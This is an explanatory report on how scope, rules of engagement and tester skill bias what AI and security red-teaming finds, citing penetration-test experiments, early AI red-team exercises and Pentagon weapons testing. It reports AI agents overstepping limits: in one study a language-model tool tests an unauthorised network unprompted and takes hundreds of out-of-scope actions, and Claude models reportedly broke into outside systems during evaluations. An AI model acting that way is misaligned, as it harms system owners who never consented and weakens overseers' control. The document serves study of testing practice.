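# How scope rules and tester skill bias what AI red-teaming finds

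## What red-team exercises are and what decides whether a flaw is reported

Red-teaming is the practice of attacking a system on behalf of its owner or a reviewer to find its flaws. A bank might hire a red team to break into its network, and an AI company might ask one to get a chatbot to give instructions for making weapons. *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (Majumdar, Pendleton and Gupta, 2025) traces the name from Prussian war games of 1812, in which red pieces stood for the enemy, through Cold War simulations and computer security to AI.

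The closest equivalent in computer security is the penetration test, an authorised attempt to break into a computer system within an agreed scope and time. The *Technical Guide to Information Security Testing and Assessment*, published in 2008 by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), describes penetration testers as imitating real attacks and mostly looking for combinations of weaknesses that together give more access than any single weakness would. A security red team has a wider brief. NIST's glossary defines it as a group that emulates an adversary against a whole organisation and also demonstrates what works for the defenders.

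AI red-teaming has no equally firm definition. A 2023 US executive order, quoted in *OpenAI's Approach to External Red Teaming for AI Models and Systems* (Ahmad, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024), described it as "a structured testing effort to find flaws and vulnerabilities in an AI system" and counted harmful or discriminatory outputs among the flaws. Participants in a December 2024 workshop on AI testing at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) generally agreed that testers should use adversarial methods, but CSET (2025) noted that it remained unclear what it means to "break" a model. When a penetration tester opens a file that was supposed to be private, there is little doubt that they have found a flaw. When a chatbot produces three paragraphs about poisons, a judge has to decide whether they are dangerous or merely unpleasant. The judge may be a person,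 but quite often it is another model.

AI red-teaming may yet get a common vocabulary. By April 2025, ISO/IEC, the joint programme of two international standards bodies, had a project for a technical specification on AI red-teaming, and its planned scope included terminology. The specification was still under development in January 2026, according to *Announcing the ISO/IEC 42119 Series* (2026), an overview by the certification company SGS.

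### From the contract to the report

The Japan AI Safety Institute red-teamed broadly the kind of chatbot a company might build to answer employees' questions by looking things up in internal documents, and used the experience to revise its guide to red-teaming in March 2025. The guide's fifteen steps give a fair picture of how an exercise goes, or at least of how a careful public body thinks it should go.

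In the annex to the Japan AI Safety Institute's *Guide to Red Teaming Methodology on AI Safety* (2025), a red-team exercise begins with a proposal. The manager responsible for a company's chatbot, or the company's security department, writes down the purpose, target, schedule and cost, and executives approve them. The manager then finds the budget and staff. A company without enough expertise hires outside testers, under a contract that should cover confidential information, security measures, audits and a ban on subcontracting. The institute also suggests a clause on liability for problems during the exercise.

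The next step is to set the scope, which is the systems, versions, kinds of harm and attack methods that the exercise may cover. The red team draws up the plan, but the chatbot's manager, who has a release date to meet, helps decide the scope and duration. The institute also wants the attackers to be independent of the manager, and it is not obvious how a company can ensure that while giving the manager a say in the plan.

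The first edition of the Japan AI Safety Institute's *Guide to Red Teaming Methodology on AI Safety* (2024) lists what the parties have to settle. They decide whether the testers get inside information about the system (white-box testing) or start with what an outsider would know (black-box testing), and whether they attack the live chatbot or a copy that may behave differently. They also decide whether the imagined attacker comes in over the internet or is in the office, and whether the testers must carry an attack through to the end or only show signs that it could work. Some of these choices are limited in advance. If the company rents its language model (the program that generates the chatbot's text) from a commercial provider, the testers can normally attack the model only from outside, and the provider's licence may cap the number of queries.

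A test also has rules of engagement, which are written limits on what testers may do to whatever is in scope. For example, the company may put the document store in scope but forbid testers to plant a false document in it. Under the definition in NIST's *Rules of Engagement (ROE)*, the rules are set before the test starts and give testers authority to carry out the activities they cover without asking permission again. NIST's guide to penetration testing has a planning phase for rules, approval and goals, in which no testing happens, before discovery, attack and reporting.

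The testers now work out what could go wrong, with help from the company's staff and experts in its industry. They turn the worst possibilities into attack plans and rank the plans according to the time and money available. Plans that raise ethical, legal or social problems may be dropped at this stage, though the institute still wants the report to include the high-risk ones. The testers then try known attack prompts on the language model, adapt the ones that work to this chatbot, and run the adapted attacks against the whole system, adjusting them based on how it responds.

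Testers first decide which attacks succeeded. Automated attack tools report many false successes, so the institute has experts check them by hand, and the testers record why they counted each successful attack. The manager responsible for the product and other interested parties review this draft for factual errors. The manager then writes the final report, which estimates how likely each attack is and how much it could harm the business, and presents it to the executives if necessary. Executives may therefore learn of a flaw only through the manager's account.

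When OpenAI brings in outside experts, its internal teams generally choose the first areas to test, because they have seen the early results. The outsiders can then refine or widen the list. OpenAI also decides which version of the model they get and writes their instructions. The testers hand in their prompts and the model's answers, often with a category and a risk rating. Ahmad and colleagues describe how the company then determines whether an existing policy covers each example and whether the example violates it. Where no policy applies, staff have to decide whether to write one or to change how they want the model to behave. The developer therefore makes the final decision about what counts as a flaw, and Ahmad and colleagues acknowledge that outside testers may have different expectations of what is safe or acceptable.

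A finding is a flaw that a tester has reported and the judge has accepted as valid. One finding on OpenAI's GPT-4o was that the model sometimes imitated the user's voice when it answered.

### A simple model of reporting

There are three places in all this where a flaw can drop out. It may lie outside the scope. It may lie inside the scope, but no tester reaches it in the time allowed. Or a tester reaches it and the judge rejects it. For a single flaw, the chance of ending up in the report is then

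P(reported) = s × [1 − ∏(1 − p_j)] × g

Here s is 1 if the flaw is in scope and 0 if it is not, p_j is tester j's chance of finding it, and g is the chance that the judge accepts it once someone finds it. Tester j misses the flaw with probability 1 − p_j. Multiplying these probabilities across testers (the ∏ sign) gives the chance that everyone misses it, so the bracket, which is 1 minus that product, is the chance that at least one tester finds it.

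Suppose each tester has a 20% chance of finding the flaw. Five testers who work independently all miss it with probability 0.8^5, or about 33%, so at least one finds it with probability 67%. With ten testers, that probability rises to 89%. If the judge accepts four out of five flaws of this kind, the probability for five testers falls to 54%. If the flaw is out of scope, s is 0, so the product is 0 however many testers there are.

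The chance of discovering a flaw, p_j, depends on the testers' time, resources, skills, instructions and access to the system, so the same flaw can have a different p_j with different testers or different hours. The US government's catalogue of security controls, as reproduced in the Center for Threat-Informed Defense's *NIST 800-53 CA-8*, includes the first three of these factors. It describes penetration testing as a way to determine how well a system resists adversaries within constraints that "include time, resources, and skills".

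A team with unequal skills can have the same 67% chance, for example if four testers each have a 5% chance and a fifth has a 60% chance. Losing the fifth tester would leave this team with a 19% chance, while losing one member of the team of equals would leave that team with 59%. Headcount therefore doesn't show how much an exercise depends on one person's skill.

The calculation is also valid only if the testers are independent. They may well not be, since people in the same trade read the same papers and run the same tools. Suppose all five use the same attack tool, and there is a 50% chance that the tool cannot find this kind of flaw. If it can, each tester independently has a 40% chance of finding the flaw. Each tester's overall chance is still 20%, but the team's is now half of 1 − 0.6^5, or about 46%. Adding more testers with the same tool cannot raise it above 50%.

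The formula also assumes that the judge rules on each flaw only once. If the judge instead rules on each tester's report separately, and the verdicts vary at random, extra reports give the flaw more chances to be accepted. With g at 50%, five testers get it accepted 41% of the time instead of 34%. If the company's policy doesn't cover that kind of flaw, g is 0 and extra reports don't help.

### Omission and variation

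Some flaws go unreported because the scope excludes them, the judge does not count them, or every tester uses the same tool, which misses them. This is systematic omission, and repeating the exercise does not reduce it unless the scope, the rules, the judge or the tools change. Other flaws go unreported because of who happened to be testing that week and what they tried. This is variation between testers, and repetition reduces it, as going from one tester to five did in the example.

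The distinction matters for how a company spends its money. CSET observed that most AI exercises cover a single model in isolation, which makes sense given how little time testers have. But an app built on that model may exchange data with a search engine or a weather service, and a flaw that arises only in that exchange has s = 0 in a model-only exercise. A company that doubles the number of testers in such an exercise will learn more about the model but nothing new about the exchange.

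Coverage is the share of a system's real flaws that an exercise had a realistic chance of finding. Suppose the document chatbot has ten flaws. Four are out of scope, and a fifth appears only in a language that none of the testers speaks, so coverage is 50%. If five testers each have a 20% chance of finding each remaining flaw, and a judge accepts four in five of the flaws they find, the report will contain 2.7 flaws on average. Readers of a real report cannot calculate coverage from the number of findings, because nobody knows the total number of flaws. They can judge it only from the scope, the team and the hours. For the same reason, a clean report, one with no flaw of the kind the testers looked for, does not prove that there was none to find.

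Reproducibility is how consistently a repeated attack or exercise gives the same result. Language models generate text partly at random, so a prompt that fails today may work tomorrow. If an attack works one time in ten, a tester who tries it once will most likely rule it out, while a tester who tries it ten times has a 65% chance of seeing it work at least once. The Japan AI Safety Institute therefore wants testers to decide in advance what counts as success and how many times they will repeat an attack.

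Results also vary between whole exercises. If two separate teams of five test the chatbot, each of the five flaws within their reach has a 44% chance of being found by only one team, before any judge has looked at it. The teams always agree on the four flaws outside the scope, because neither looks for them. Close agreement between two exercises is therefore no evidence that either covered much of the system.

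## How much penetration testers differ on the same target

Clients who hire several firms to test the same or similar systems have probably noticed that the results vary "quite a bit", according to *What Makes a Quality Penetration Test* (2026), by the penetration-testing firm Pulse Security. It attributes this to how much time testers have, how their firm makes its money, and what the individual tester brings to the job. This is a practitioner's impression. Measuring the variation requires paying many people to do the same job separately, but two recent experiments did so, with ten testers in 2025 and forty in 2026.

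### Ten professionals on one university network

*Comparing AI Agents to Cybersecurity Professionals in Real-World Penetration Testing* (Lin, Jones and colleagues, 2025) reports on ten security professionals hired to attack the computer science networks of a large research university. The scope covered about 8,000 hosts (computers and other devices with a network address). Every tester got the same instructions, a similar machine to attack from, a student-level account and a flat fee of $2,000, and the researchers asked each for at least ten hours of work. The researchers planted no flaws, so the testers were looking for ones that remained despite the university's monthly scans.

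The testers made between 3 and 13 valid findings each and together found 49 distinct flaws. The valid reports in the paper's results table add up to 69, so the average tester found about 7 of the 49, or 14%. The top two found 13 each, or 27%. These percentages don't measure coverage, because the 49 include only flaws that somebody found.

Eight of the ten testers found that they could take over a Windows machine through TinyPilot, a device for controlling a computer remotely. Six got into a Dell management console, usually because it still had its factory password. These two flaws account for 14 of the 69 reports. The remaining 55 reports cover the other 47 flaws, so at least 39 flaws had only one finder.

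If the university had hired only two of the ten testers, picked at random, it would have received about seven findings from each. On average, only about one finding would have appeared in both reports, most likely one of the two popular flaws. Either report would still have looked respectable, because all ten testers found at least one critical flaw that gave them system or administrator access. Since only one tester found each of so many flaws, the ten together probably missed a good deal.

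Some of the variation may come from how testers write reports. One tester listed three generations of outdated Dell consoles as three findings, while another combined several weaknesses in a remote-login service into one. Pulse Security usually puts everything an automated scanner could have caught into a single "hardening" finding. Lin and colleagues also told their testers to put serious flaws first and judge for themselves what was worth their time, so a tester may have seen an outdated web server and left it out. But reporting choices can't explain all of the variation. Only one of the ten testers reported that a university application would run an attacker's database commands and reveal users' login details, a flaw the researchers rated critical.

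Recordings of the testers' screens show some of how they miss flaws. One of the strongest testers noticed a directory server that others reported as a flaw, noted that it was worth investigating later, and never went back to it. The stronger testers generally checked the output of their scanning tools by hand, while the weaker ones relied on the tools too much. However, the researchers who described this pattern were observing ten people and already knew their scores.

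Active time did not correlate with success. The researchers counted a tester as active if they had typed something within a three-minute window. This measure is rather crude, because a tester who starts a long scan and steps away counts as idle even while the scan does useful work. The result is also weak evidence about what another week of testing would have added.

Testers who differ in most other ways can still miss the same flaw when they use the same tools. All ten missed one in an older Dell console because its encryption was so outdated that modern browsers would not load the login page, and the testers gave up. ARTEMIS, an AI agent built by the researchers, got in because it worked from the command line, where it could switch off the security check. It came second in the overall ranking of people and AI agents, with nine valid findings in its better configuration. But it missed the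 TinyPilot takeover that eight people had found, because it struggled with graphical interfaces.

The researchers then gave ARTEMIS hints of varying detail about four flaws that people had found and it had missed, and it found each one at least once. They concluded that it mainly struggled to recognise where a flaw might be, since it could carry out the attack once told where to look. The same may be true of people, but the researchers did not test this by giving the human testers hints.

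This much disagreement may not be typical. Lin's testers had up to ten hours of active work over four days, while most penetration tests last one to two weeks. With 8,000 hosts to choose from, the testers could easily spend that time on different ones. They would probably agree more on a smaller target or with a longer deadline. Lin and colleagues also warn that ten people are too few for reliable statistical tests.

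### Forty testers, half of them with a language model

In *Beyond Automation*, Yu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) gave every tester an identical copy of an artificial network. An outer zone faced the internet, and three internal zones sat behind a firewall. The testers had eight hours and knew only the address of the entrance and what they were authorised to attack.

The researchers recruited 40 people and sorted them into 20 pairs, mainly by their experience of penetration testing. In each pair, they randomly chose one person to get Claude Code, a program that lets a language model run commands and write code, with DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash as the model. The other person could not use any language model. Reviewers checked the evidence for each finding, merged duplicates, and gave 8 points for a critical flaw, 5 for a high-severity one, and 3, 2 or 1 for less severe ones.

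| Yu and colleagues' results | Without the model | With the model |
|---|---|---|
| Findings per tester, mean | 5.6 | 15.3 |
| Findings per tester, median | 2 | 14 |
| Score, mean | 26.75 | 65.95 |
| Score, median | 13 | 56.5 |
| Highest individual score | 158 | 135 |
| Distinct findings by the group | 62 | 104 |
| Testers with findings on the internal network | 3 of 20 (15%) | 13 of 20 (65%) |
| Out-of-scope actions | 8 | 505 |

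The tester with the model scored higher in 18 of the 20 pairs, but the highest score overall went to someone working without it.

The testers without the model averaged 5.6 findings each, but their median was 2, so at least half of them found two flaws or fewer on a network where the group found 62. The firewall explains much of this. The 17 who never got past it had findings on 1.6 machines on average, while the three who did had findings on 8. With the model, the corresponding averages were 1.9 and 7.8. Testers who got past the firewall therefore had findings on about as many machines with or without the model, but many more of those with the model got past it.

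A tester who fails to get through the firewall can't find any of the flaws behind it. The simple formula in the previous section doesn't account for this because it treats one flaw at a time. A little skill or luck at one step can determine whether a tester finds dozens of flaws, so two testers of nearly equal ability can hand in reports of very different lengths.

On average, testers without the model each found 9% of their group's combined findings, and testers with it each found 15%. These shares are similar to the 14% on the university network, although this target was smaller. But the comparison is rough, because groups of twenty accumulate more distinct findings than a group of ten, and the two research teams used different rules for deciding when two findings were the same.

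The two groups had 46 findings in common. The group that used the model found 58 flaws that the other group missed, but missed 16 that the other group found. Ten of those 16 were high-severity and one was critical.

#### The same model tends to find the same way in

Of the 13 model users who reached the internal network, 12 first got in through the same web application, which Yu and colleagues call GoFinance. Two of the three people who got in without the model went through the network's gateway instead, but no model user got in that way. The model tried the gateway for only one of them, who had told it to, and when the attempt failed, it went back to looking elsewhere and got in through GoFinance.

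GoFinance may have been the easiest way in, and three unaided successes are too few to show what people would normally do. Still, the pattern looks like the shared-tool problem from the previous section. Yu and colleagues tested only one model, so they could not show whether using several models would spread the attacks more widely.

When the researchers ran the model on its own with the same time budget, it kept working on a different web application and never reached the internal network. It still made 22 findings and scored 76 points, more than the average tester in either group, so someone reading only the number of findings would have thought it had done very well.

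Testers using the same model got very different results. Two of them each used about 500 million tokens, but one scored 12 and the other 135. The higher scorer intervened 83 times to direct or correct the model, and the lower scorer 14 times. Across the group, testers who intervened more often tended to score higher, with a correlation of 0.70. It is hard to know whether intervening raised scores or the reverse, because a tester who is making progress also has more decisions to make.

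Two testers' models reported that they had run out of promising attacks. One tester accepted this and stopped, but the other asked for a broader search, and the model then found another foothold and got into the internal network. Someone reading the first tester's report could easily have concluded that there was nothing more to find.

#### One written scope, forty different tests

All 40 testers had the same authorised scope, but 17 went outside it. Yu and colleagues counted each action against an unauthorised machine, and each sweep of an unauthorised part of the network, as one out-of-scope action. Two of the 20 testers without the model took 8 out-of-scope actions between them, while 15 of the 20 with the model took 505.

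Four people took 87% of the 505 out-of-scope actions, between 85 and 133 each, so the number of people who took any is a better guide than the total to what a typical model user did. After leaving out those four and the testers paired with them, the researchers still found out-of-scope actions by 11 of 16 model users and 2 of 16 others.

In one case, a tester asked the model to check its connection to two authorised parts of the network. The model found a third part and began testing it without further instructions. In another case, the model included an out-of-scope network among its suggested options, and the tester picked it. The model later identified the network as missing from the original authorisation but continued because the tester had approved it. The tester may have assumed that all the options were allowed.

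On a real job, these machines might have belonged to another company. The out-of-scope actions also took up part of an eight-hour test. A client who wants to know what testers examined therefore needs a record of what they and their tools did, because the contract's scope covers only what they were supposed to examine. Because neither written instructions nor human supervision reliably prevented out-of-scope actions, Yu and colleagues recommend blocking them technically, for example by restricting network access.

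### Do experience and certificates predict who finds more?

If a client could pick out the best testers in advance, the variation would matter less. The obvious place to look is their CVs.

The ten professionals on the university network rated their own hacking skill from 0 to 10, and in this small group the ratings had some predictive value. The four who gave themselves an 8 averaged nearly 10 valid findings, while the six who gave themselves a 6 or 7 averaged 5. But one of the four who chose 8 came only seventh among the ten people in the researchers' ranking, despite running a penetration-testing firm and having discovered critical flaws in software with at least half a million users. Certificates were a poor guide to results. Four testers listed the OSCP (Offensive Security Certified Professional), which employers often ask for, and they made 7, 7, 3 and 3 valid findings.

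A smaller example comes from the cheap end of the market. *Penetration Testing and Low-Cost Freelancing*, a blog post, describes hiring seven freelancers with glowing reviews, for between $20 and $400, to test a login form built with two serious flaws that automated tools would miss. One was a misspelled instruction to the browser, which revealed a code for logging in as administrator, and the other was a password hidden in a deliberately tangled database query.

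Five of the seven freelancers found neither flaw. One found only the password and misunderstood what was wrong, and another found only the misspelling. Both of them claimed to hold the OSCP, while the person who claimed over 20 years of experience found neither flaw. One freelancer also ran a suspicious program that the writer had left on the page as a trap. Seven people with unverified CVs can't show whether the OSCP indicates skill, and most of them charged so little that they could hardly have afforded to do more than run a scanner. But good customer reviews evidently didn't help identify the better testers, perhaps because most customers can't tell what a tester missed.

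Studies of code review have larger samples. Code reviewers read source code, while penetration testers usually attack the running program, but both look for flaws in something other people built. *Towards Evidence-Based Assessment of Factors Contributing to the Introduction and Detection*, a doctoral dissertation from the University of California, Berkeley, describes an experiment in which 30 hired reviewers examined a small web application with seven known flaws. None of them found all seven. Their effectiveness was generally low and varied considerably, and it did not correlate with experience or education. Reviewers who reported more real flaws also tended to report more false ones.

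In *The Effect of Security Education and Expertise on Security Assessments*, Allodi, Cremonini and colleagues (2018) cite that experiment's finding that reviewers with more years in security tended to find fewer flaws. They also describe a programming experiment in which years of programming experience did make a difference, and suggest that familiarity with the particular task matters more than professional status.

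In one experiment, 73 people rated the severity of 30 known software flaws from short written descriptions. The participants were 35 computing students without security training, 19 students who had studied security for three or four years, and 19 security professionals. Security training or experience improved accuracy, but the professionals had no clear advantage over the security students. Participants didn't have to find the flaws, so the results are evidence only about how well people judge them. The rating system was also new to everyone, which may have reduced the benefit of the professionals' experience.

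These results are compatible because security knowledge can separate competent testers from beginners without predicting which of two competent testers will do better on a particular test. Lin and colleagues had already selected their ten testers partly for their qualifications, so qualifications could explain less of the remaining difference in performance. A client who has rejected the obviously unqualified applicants faces much the same problem, and hiring a second tester may be safer than trying to identify the best one.

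What reviewers think they are looking for can also greatly affect what they find. In *Less is More*, Braz, Aeberhard and colleagues (2022) asked 150 people, most with at least three years of professional experience, to review code containing two security flaws: an error message that revealed sensitive information and weak encryption. Some participants were asked only to review the code, while others were told that the researchers were interested in security. The researchers estimated that mentioning security made people eight times more likely to detect the flaws. Adding a security checklist did not significantly improve detection further, even when the checklist was written specifically for the code and its flaws. Some apparent differences in talent may therefore come from how people understood the task.

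### Whether the comparison holds for AI systems

Sinha, Grimes and colleagues (2025) argue in *From Firewalls to Frontiers* that AI red-teaming is a specialised branch of security red-teaming. A chatbot or AI agent is a model inside many layers of ordinary software, and an attacker will use whichever part is weakest. They point to a review of 69 papers on security red teams and 99 on AI red teams. None of the security papers described a team exploiting an AI component, while the AI papers left out several standard stages of a security test, such as planning the engagement and scanning the target. Sinha and colleagues would like the two groups to work together, and AI testers to adopt the security profession's written rules, realistic models of attackers and disclosure practices.

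Others think AI systems are fundamentally different from other software. According to Sinha and colleagues, supporters of this view want separate centres for reporting AI flaws and separate rewards for finding them, with their own rules. They worry that computer security practices would impose the wrong structure on a fast-changing field. Sinha and colleagues reply that attackers do not care whether a problem is an AI problem or a software problem, and that parts that are safe individually can be unsafe in combination.

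Sinha and colleagues accept many of the differences, though. AI models fail in ways that their makers do not foresee and often cannot explain afterwards. Some weaknesses have no known fix. Researchers have been fooling image classifiers with slightly altered images for over a decade, with little progress on a defence. The harms also go beyond stolen data or broken services to include effects on a user's mental health. But they answer that security teams already live with some unfixable flaws, for example in computer processors, and that the profession has adapted to new technologies before.

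Sinha and colleagues are surely right about systems like the document chatbot in the previous section, where a flaw may lie in the document store as easily as in the model. The measurements of disagreement are harder to apply to AI red-teaming. It is reasonable to expect AI testers to differ at least as much as Lin's ten professionals did, because they can type almost anything into a chatbot, which gives them even more places to look than 8,000 hosts do, and they too have limited time. But if they all use the same model to write their attacks, they may converge on the same few, as Yu's testers did on GoFinance.

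But AI testers can also disagree by chance, which rarely happens with a factory password because it works every time. Suppose a certain prompt works on a chatbot 30% of the time. If two testers each send it once, there is a 42% chance that one will succeed and the other will fail. Testers with identical skills and ideas could therefore hand in different reports. To measure how much the testers themselves differ, an experimenter would first have to repeat each attack enough times to average out this noise.

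Measured agreement between testers also depends on how findings are counted. Yu's reviewers could treat two findings by one tester as duplicates if they involved the same machine, point of attack and result. But suppose five testers get a chatbot to explain how to make the same poison, each with a different method, such as asking for a story or asking in another language. If the judge counts harmful results, there is one finding, which all five testers made, and a figure like the 14% on the university network could be 100%. Counting methods of attack instead gives five findings, each made by one tester, and the figure could be 20%.

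Sinha and colleagues suggest a partial remedy, at least for flaws with no known fix. They would treat each such flaw as a class and each specific attack as a separate vulnerability within it, much as security catalogues separate a general type of weakness from its occurrence in a particular product. Researchers could then calculate how much testers' findings overlap at both levels.

They would still have to agree on what counts as harm. The two experts who rated the severity of Yu's findings gave the same rating to 115 of 128, but they were using a fixed scale that ran from harmless information to complete control of a machine. No comparable scale exists for everything a chatbot might say.

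## What scope and rules of engagement leave untested

Adding testers doesn't help find a flaw that is out of scope. The rules of an exercise can restrict which systems and versions are tested, which harms testers look for, what methods and access they have, and which results count as flaws.

### Six early exercises on AI models

The first AI developers to red-team their models set very different restrictions. *Red-Teaming for Generative AI* (Feffer, Sinha and colleagues, 2024) compares six exercises found in news stories and public reports. Companies ran five of them on their own models, and the sixth took place at DEF CON, a hacker convention.

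| Feffer and colleagues' six exercises | Run by | Attackers | Rounds | Harmful outputs made public |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 1 | Anthropic | Crowdworkers | One | Yes, with all 38,961 attacks |
| Various models | DEF CON | People at the event | One | No |
| GPT-4 | OpenAI | Subject experts | Several | Some examples |
| Bing Chat | Microsoft | Subject experts | Several | No |
| Claude 2 | Anthropic | Subject experts | One | No |
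| Gopher | DeepMind | Language models | One | Some examples |

The experts who attacked Claude 2 looked for national security risks, but testers were more commonly asked to find anything "harmful". Crowdworkers had a time limit per person or task, while experts had fewer limits on time and computing power. Anthropic did not publish the details of the Claude 2 findings because it considered them too sensitive.

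Feffer and colleagues concluded that presenting red-teaming as a cure for every risk came close to "security theater", meaning measures that make people feel safer without making them much safer. They saw some value in red-teaming and accepted that it might work well out of public view, but they argued that the public discussion of it did more to reassure regulators than to offer a concrete solution.

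Six exercises on models that are now long out of date are weak evidence about red-teaming today. They were also the ones that got publicity, and the companies may have tested far more than they disclosed, as Feffer and colleagues acknowledged. But the complaint about disclosure applies regardless of the models' age. If a company announces that experts have red-teamed its chatbot but doesn't say what they were allowed to do, outsiders can't tell which flaws the experts could have found.

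### What each kind of restriction hides

Testers often get a different version of the system than the public uses. Cybersecurity evaluations normally leave out the safeguards against hacking that released models have, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026). That assessment covers four incidents in which Claude models broke into outside organisations' systems during such evaluations. One of them involved an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 in January 2026.

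Removing the safeguards lets testers see what the model could do for someone who got round them, but they then can't find flaws in the safeguards themselves, such as a filter that catches a request in English and misses it in Welsh. If they test the released version, a filter that blocks every hacking request also hides what the model behind it would do. If they test an early version, the developer may go on training the model afterwards, which can remove flaws that the testers found and add new ones that nobody has looked for.

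Sometimes nobody has a full list of what the scope should include. Anthropic first searched for break-ins like these in about 141,000 transcripts (records of what the model did) from cybersecurity evaluations in which it believed Claude could have got online. The automated search missed another set of transcripts in which Claude had internet access. Staff came across that set in August 2026 while gathering records to share with the evaluation group METR, and it contained the fourth break-in. Anthropic was searching old records rather than running a red-team exercise, but a company listing its chatbots for a red team could easily miss one in the same way.

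Restrictions on harms are easier to see, at least when the developer states them. In a pilot risk report, Anthropic argued that its summer 2025 models posed no significant risk of sabotage, which it defined as actions the models took on their own that contributed significantly to a later catastrophe. Anthropic stated in the introduction that it had excluded threats in which people deliberately set out to do harm, as well as sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) and test-hardcoding (writing code that passes the tests without solving the problem). This narrow scope allows a more thorough answer about sabotage, but the argument would still hold if a model could help a terrorist plan an attack.

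Rules about methods can make testers very unlikely to find a flaw even when it is in scope. Suppose an attack works once in 5,000 attempts and the model's provider caps the testers at 1,000 queries. The testers have an 18% chance of seeing it work even if they spend every query on it. A criminal who opens enough accounts to send 20,000 queries has a 98% chance.

Access affects what testers can try and how well they can interpret the results. The crowdworkers and most of the experts in Feffer's six exercises could use the models only through an API, an interface that takes in a prompt and returns an answer, although some experts got versions without safety guardrails. Testers who see only the answers may be unable to tell whether the model refused a request or a separate filter blocked it. The difference matters because the model may comply once an attack gets past the filter. Testers with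 the model's parameters, the numbers that determine its output, can also calculate which changes to a prompt make a harmful answer more likely, while testers using an API mostly have to guess.

Finally, the method for deciding which results count can leave some failures uncounted. In the Gopher exercise, language models wrote the attacks and a program classified the replies as offensive or inoffensive. Feffer and colleagues pointed out that developers train such classifiers on existing collections of conversations, which contain only certain types of offensive reply. The attacks might elicit another type thousands of times without the classifier flagging any of them.

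A severity threshold can also limit what a search reports. After the fourth break-in, Anthropic widened its search to about 481 million transcripts. A first scan picked out 9.2 million with signs of internet access, and Claude reviewed those. The search found no other cases "of similar or worse severity". A month later, Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) described a range of less serious incidents, some on US government websites. The two statements are consistent, but the second would have surprised someone who remembered only that the first search had found nothing else.

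Bounties pay outsiders for reporting flaws, so the threshold for payment also influences which flaws they look for. Suppose a company pays only for a prompt that makes its chatbot answer questions on every forbidden topic. A tester would earn nothing for reporting a prompt that works only for questions about poisons, and so has little reason to look for one.

### The 2018 review of US weapon systems

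The same restrictions have a longer record in weapons testing. A Senate committee asked the US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the federal government for Congress, to examine how well the Pentagon protected its weapons against hackers. For *Weapon Systems Cybersecurity* (2018), GAO's auditors read reports of tests on selected weapons between 2012 and 2017 and interviewed the military's test organisations, the National Security Agency (NSA) and officials from nine of the programme offices that develop and buy weapons.

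In nearly all the major weapons they tested, the testers had found flaws that could endanger a mission. In one case, two people needed an hour to get into a system and a day to take full control of it. Another team guessed an administrator's password in nine seconds. A third put a message on the operators' screens telling them to insert two quarters to continue. In one test, the testers found that the programme had fixed only 1 of the 20 flaws identified in an earlier assessment.

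Even with these results, GAO concluded that the Pentagon probably knew about only a small part of the problem, because the tests were so limited.

Time was one of the limits. Most assessments lasted between a few days and a few weeks, and one team had only 41 hours with the system because outside events cut the test short. Pentagon officials said a determined adversary could spend months or years on the same target. The testers therefore looked for the easiest or most effective way in and did not try to list every flaw. The office of the Pentagon's Director of Operational Test and Evaluation (DOT&E) had noted that longer tests generally found more flaws. One test official objected to measuring how quickly testers could break a password, because the difference between a few hours and a few days matters little to an attacker with months to spare.

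One weapon ran partly on its contractor's corporate networks, which the test team was not allowed to attack, so the team could not fully assess it. Another team could not use classified networks to attack a weapon because of security concerns. Several tests limited or simulated the weapon's connections to other systems. An attacker would have no reason to follow these restrictions, and might well choose to attack the contractor's network if it was less well defended than the weapon.

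The tests also mostly imitated attackers of low to moderate ability. They generally left out industrial control systems, which run equipment such as a ship's engines, and devices not connected to the internet. None of the tests GAO reviewed covered counterfeit parts, so even highly skilled testers repeating them every year could have missed a tampered chip that a supplier had put in a missile.

#### The argument about inside information

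Many programme officials told GAO that their systems were secure, including some whose systems had never had a cybersecurity test. Others had test results but doubted them. Officials from one programme complained that the testers had more information and access than a real adversary would. Officials from another, where testers had asked for detailed design information, thought a test was unrealistic if the programme office had to point out the problem areas.

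The test organisations and NSA officials dismissed these complaints. They replied that real adversaries are not limited by a tester's deadline or budget, and that inside information lets a short test come closer to an attack by a moderately or highly capable adversary.

The reply is convincing if the aim is to find out whether a flaw exists. Suppose a foreign intelligence service would need six months to work out a weapon's design and two more weeks to break in. Testers with two weeks and no documents would miss the flaw. Giving them the documents makes up for the missing six months.

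The officials have a better case if they want to know how long a break-in would take, or whether a less capable attacker could manage it. Neither can be learned from testers who had the documents and succeeded in two weeks. But exploiting many of the flaws in GAO's review required no secret information. Several weapons used commercial or free software that still had its default password, which the testers had looked up on the internet.

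GAO's evidence has limits. The nine programme offices were not a representative sample, and the auditors withheld the names of the weapons to keep the review unclassified. The weapons were still in development when they were tested, so some of the flaws may have been fixed before the weapons were used. The point about scope still holds, because it depends only on the tests having had restrictions that real attackers would not have followed.

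### Pentagon tests since then

The Pentagon was still reporting similar restrictions eight years later. DOT&E's *FY 2025 Annual Report* (2026) judged testing adequate for 16 of 26 systems, partially adequate for six and inadequate for four. These ratings cover all kinds of testing, including whether weapons work in combat conditions, not just cybersecurity. But the limitations it listed include networks and subsystems that were off limits to cyber testers, safety restrictions, and tested systems that differed from the ones in service. The previous year, DOT&E had blamed inadequate testing partly on insufficient scope, tests that ended early, and a failure to test against all relevant threats, including cyberattacks.

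The proportion of adequate tests has not changed much either. It was 66% over fiscal years 2016 to 2023 and 62% in fiscal year 2025. DOT&E also recommended cyber assessments of the relevant supply chains, which suggests that the gap GAO noticed with counterfeit parts had not fully closed.

The scope of a test can shrink after it has been agreed, as happened with the US missile defence system. DOT&E found that nobody had yet rigorously tested the whole system, with its many radars, interceptors and command networks, against cyberattack in realistic conditions. The Missile Defense Agency had planned such tests but struggled to keep them at their intended size. Other tests ran late, some parts of the system were unavailable, and the agency later decided that other parts could not be tested in their current form. Anyone who read only the original plan would have overestimated how much was tested.

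The Pentagon has made some progress. Officials told GAO in 2018 that they were doing more long-term assessments, and DOT&E's cyber programme supported more than 70 assessment events in fiscal year 2025. One multi-year assessment covered an Air Force research network. But during large military exercises, commanders were still wary of simulated cyberattacks that could disrupt training, and allowed mainly controlled attacks with small effects.

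### What restrictions protect

The commanders' caution is understandable. GAO described a test that had to stop for safety reasons after the testers only scanned the system. The case for restrictions is even stronger when the target belongs to somebody else, because a contractor or website owner may never have agreed to any risk.

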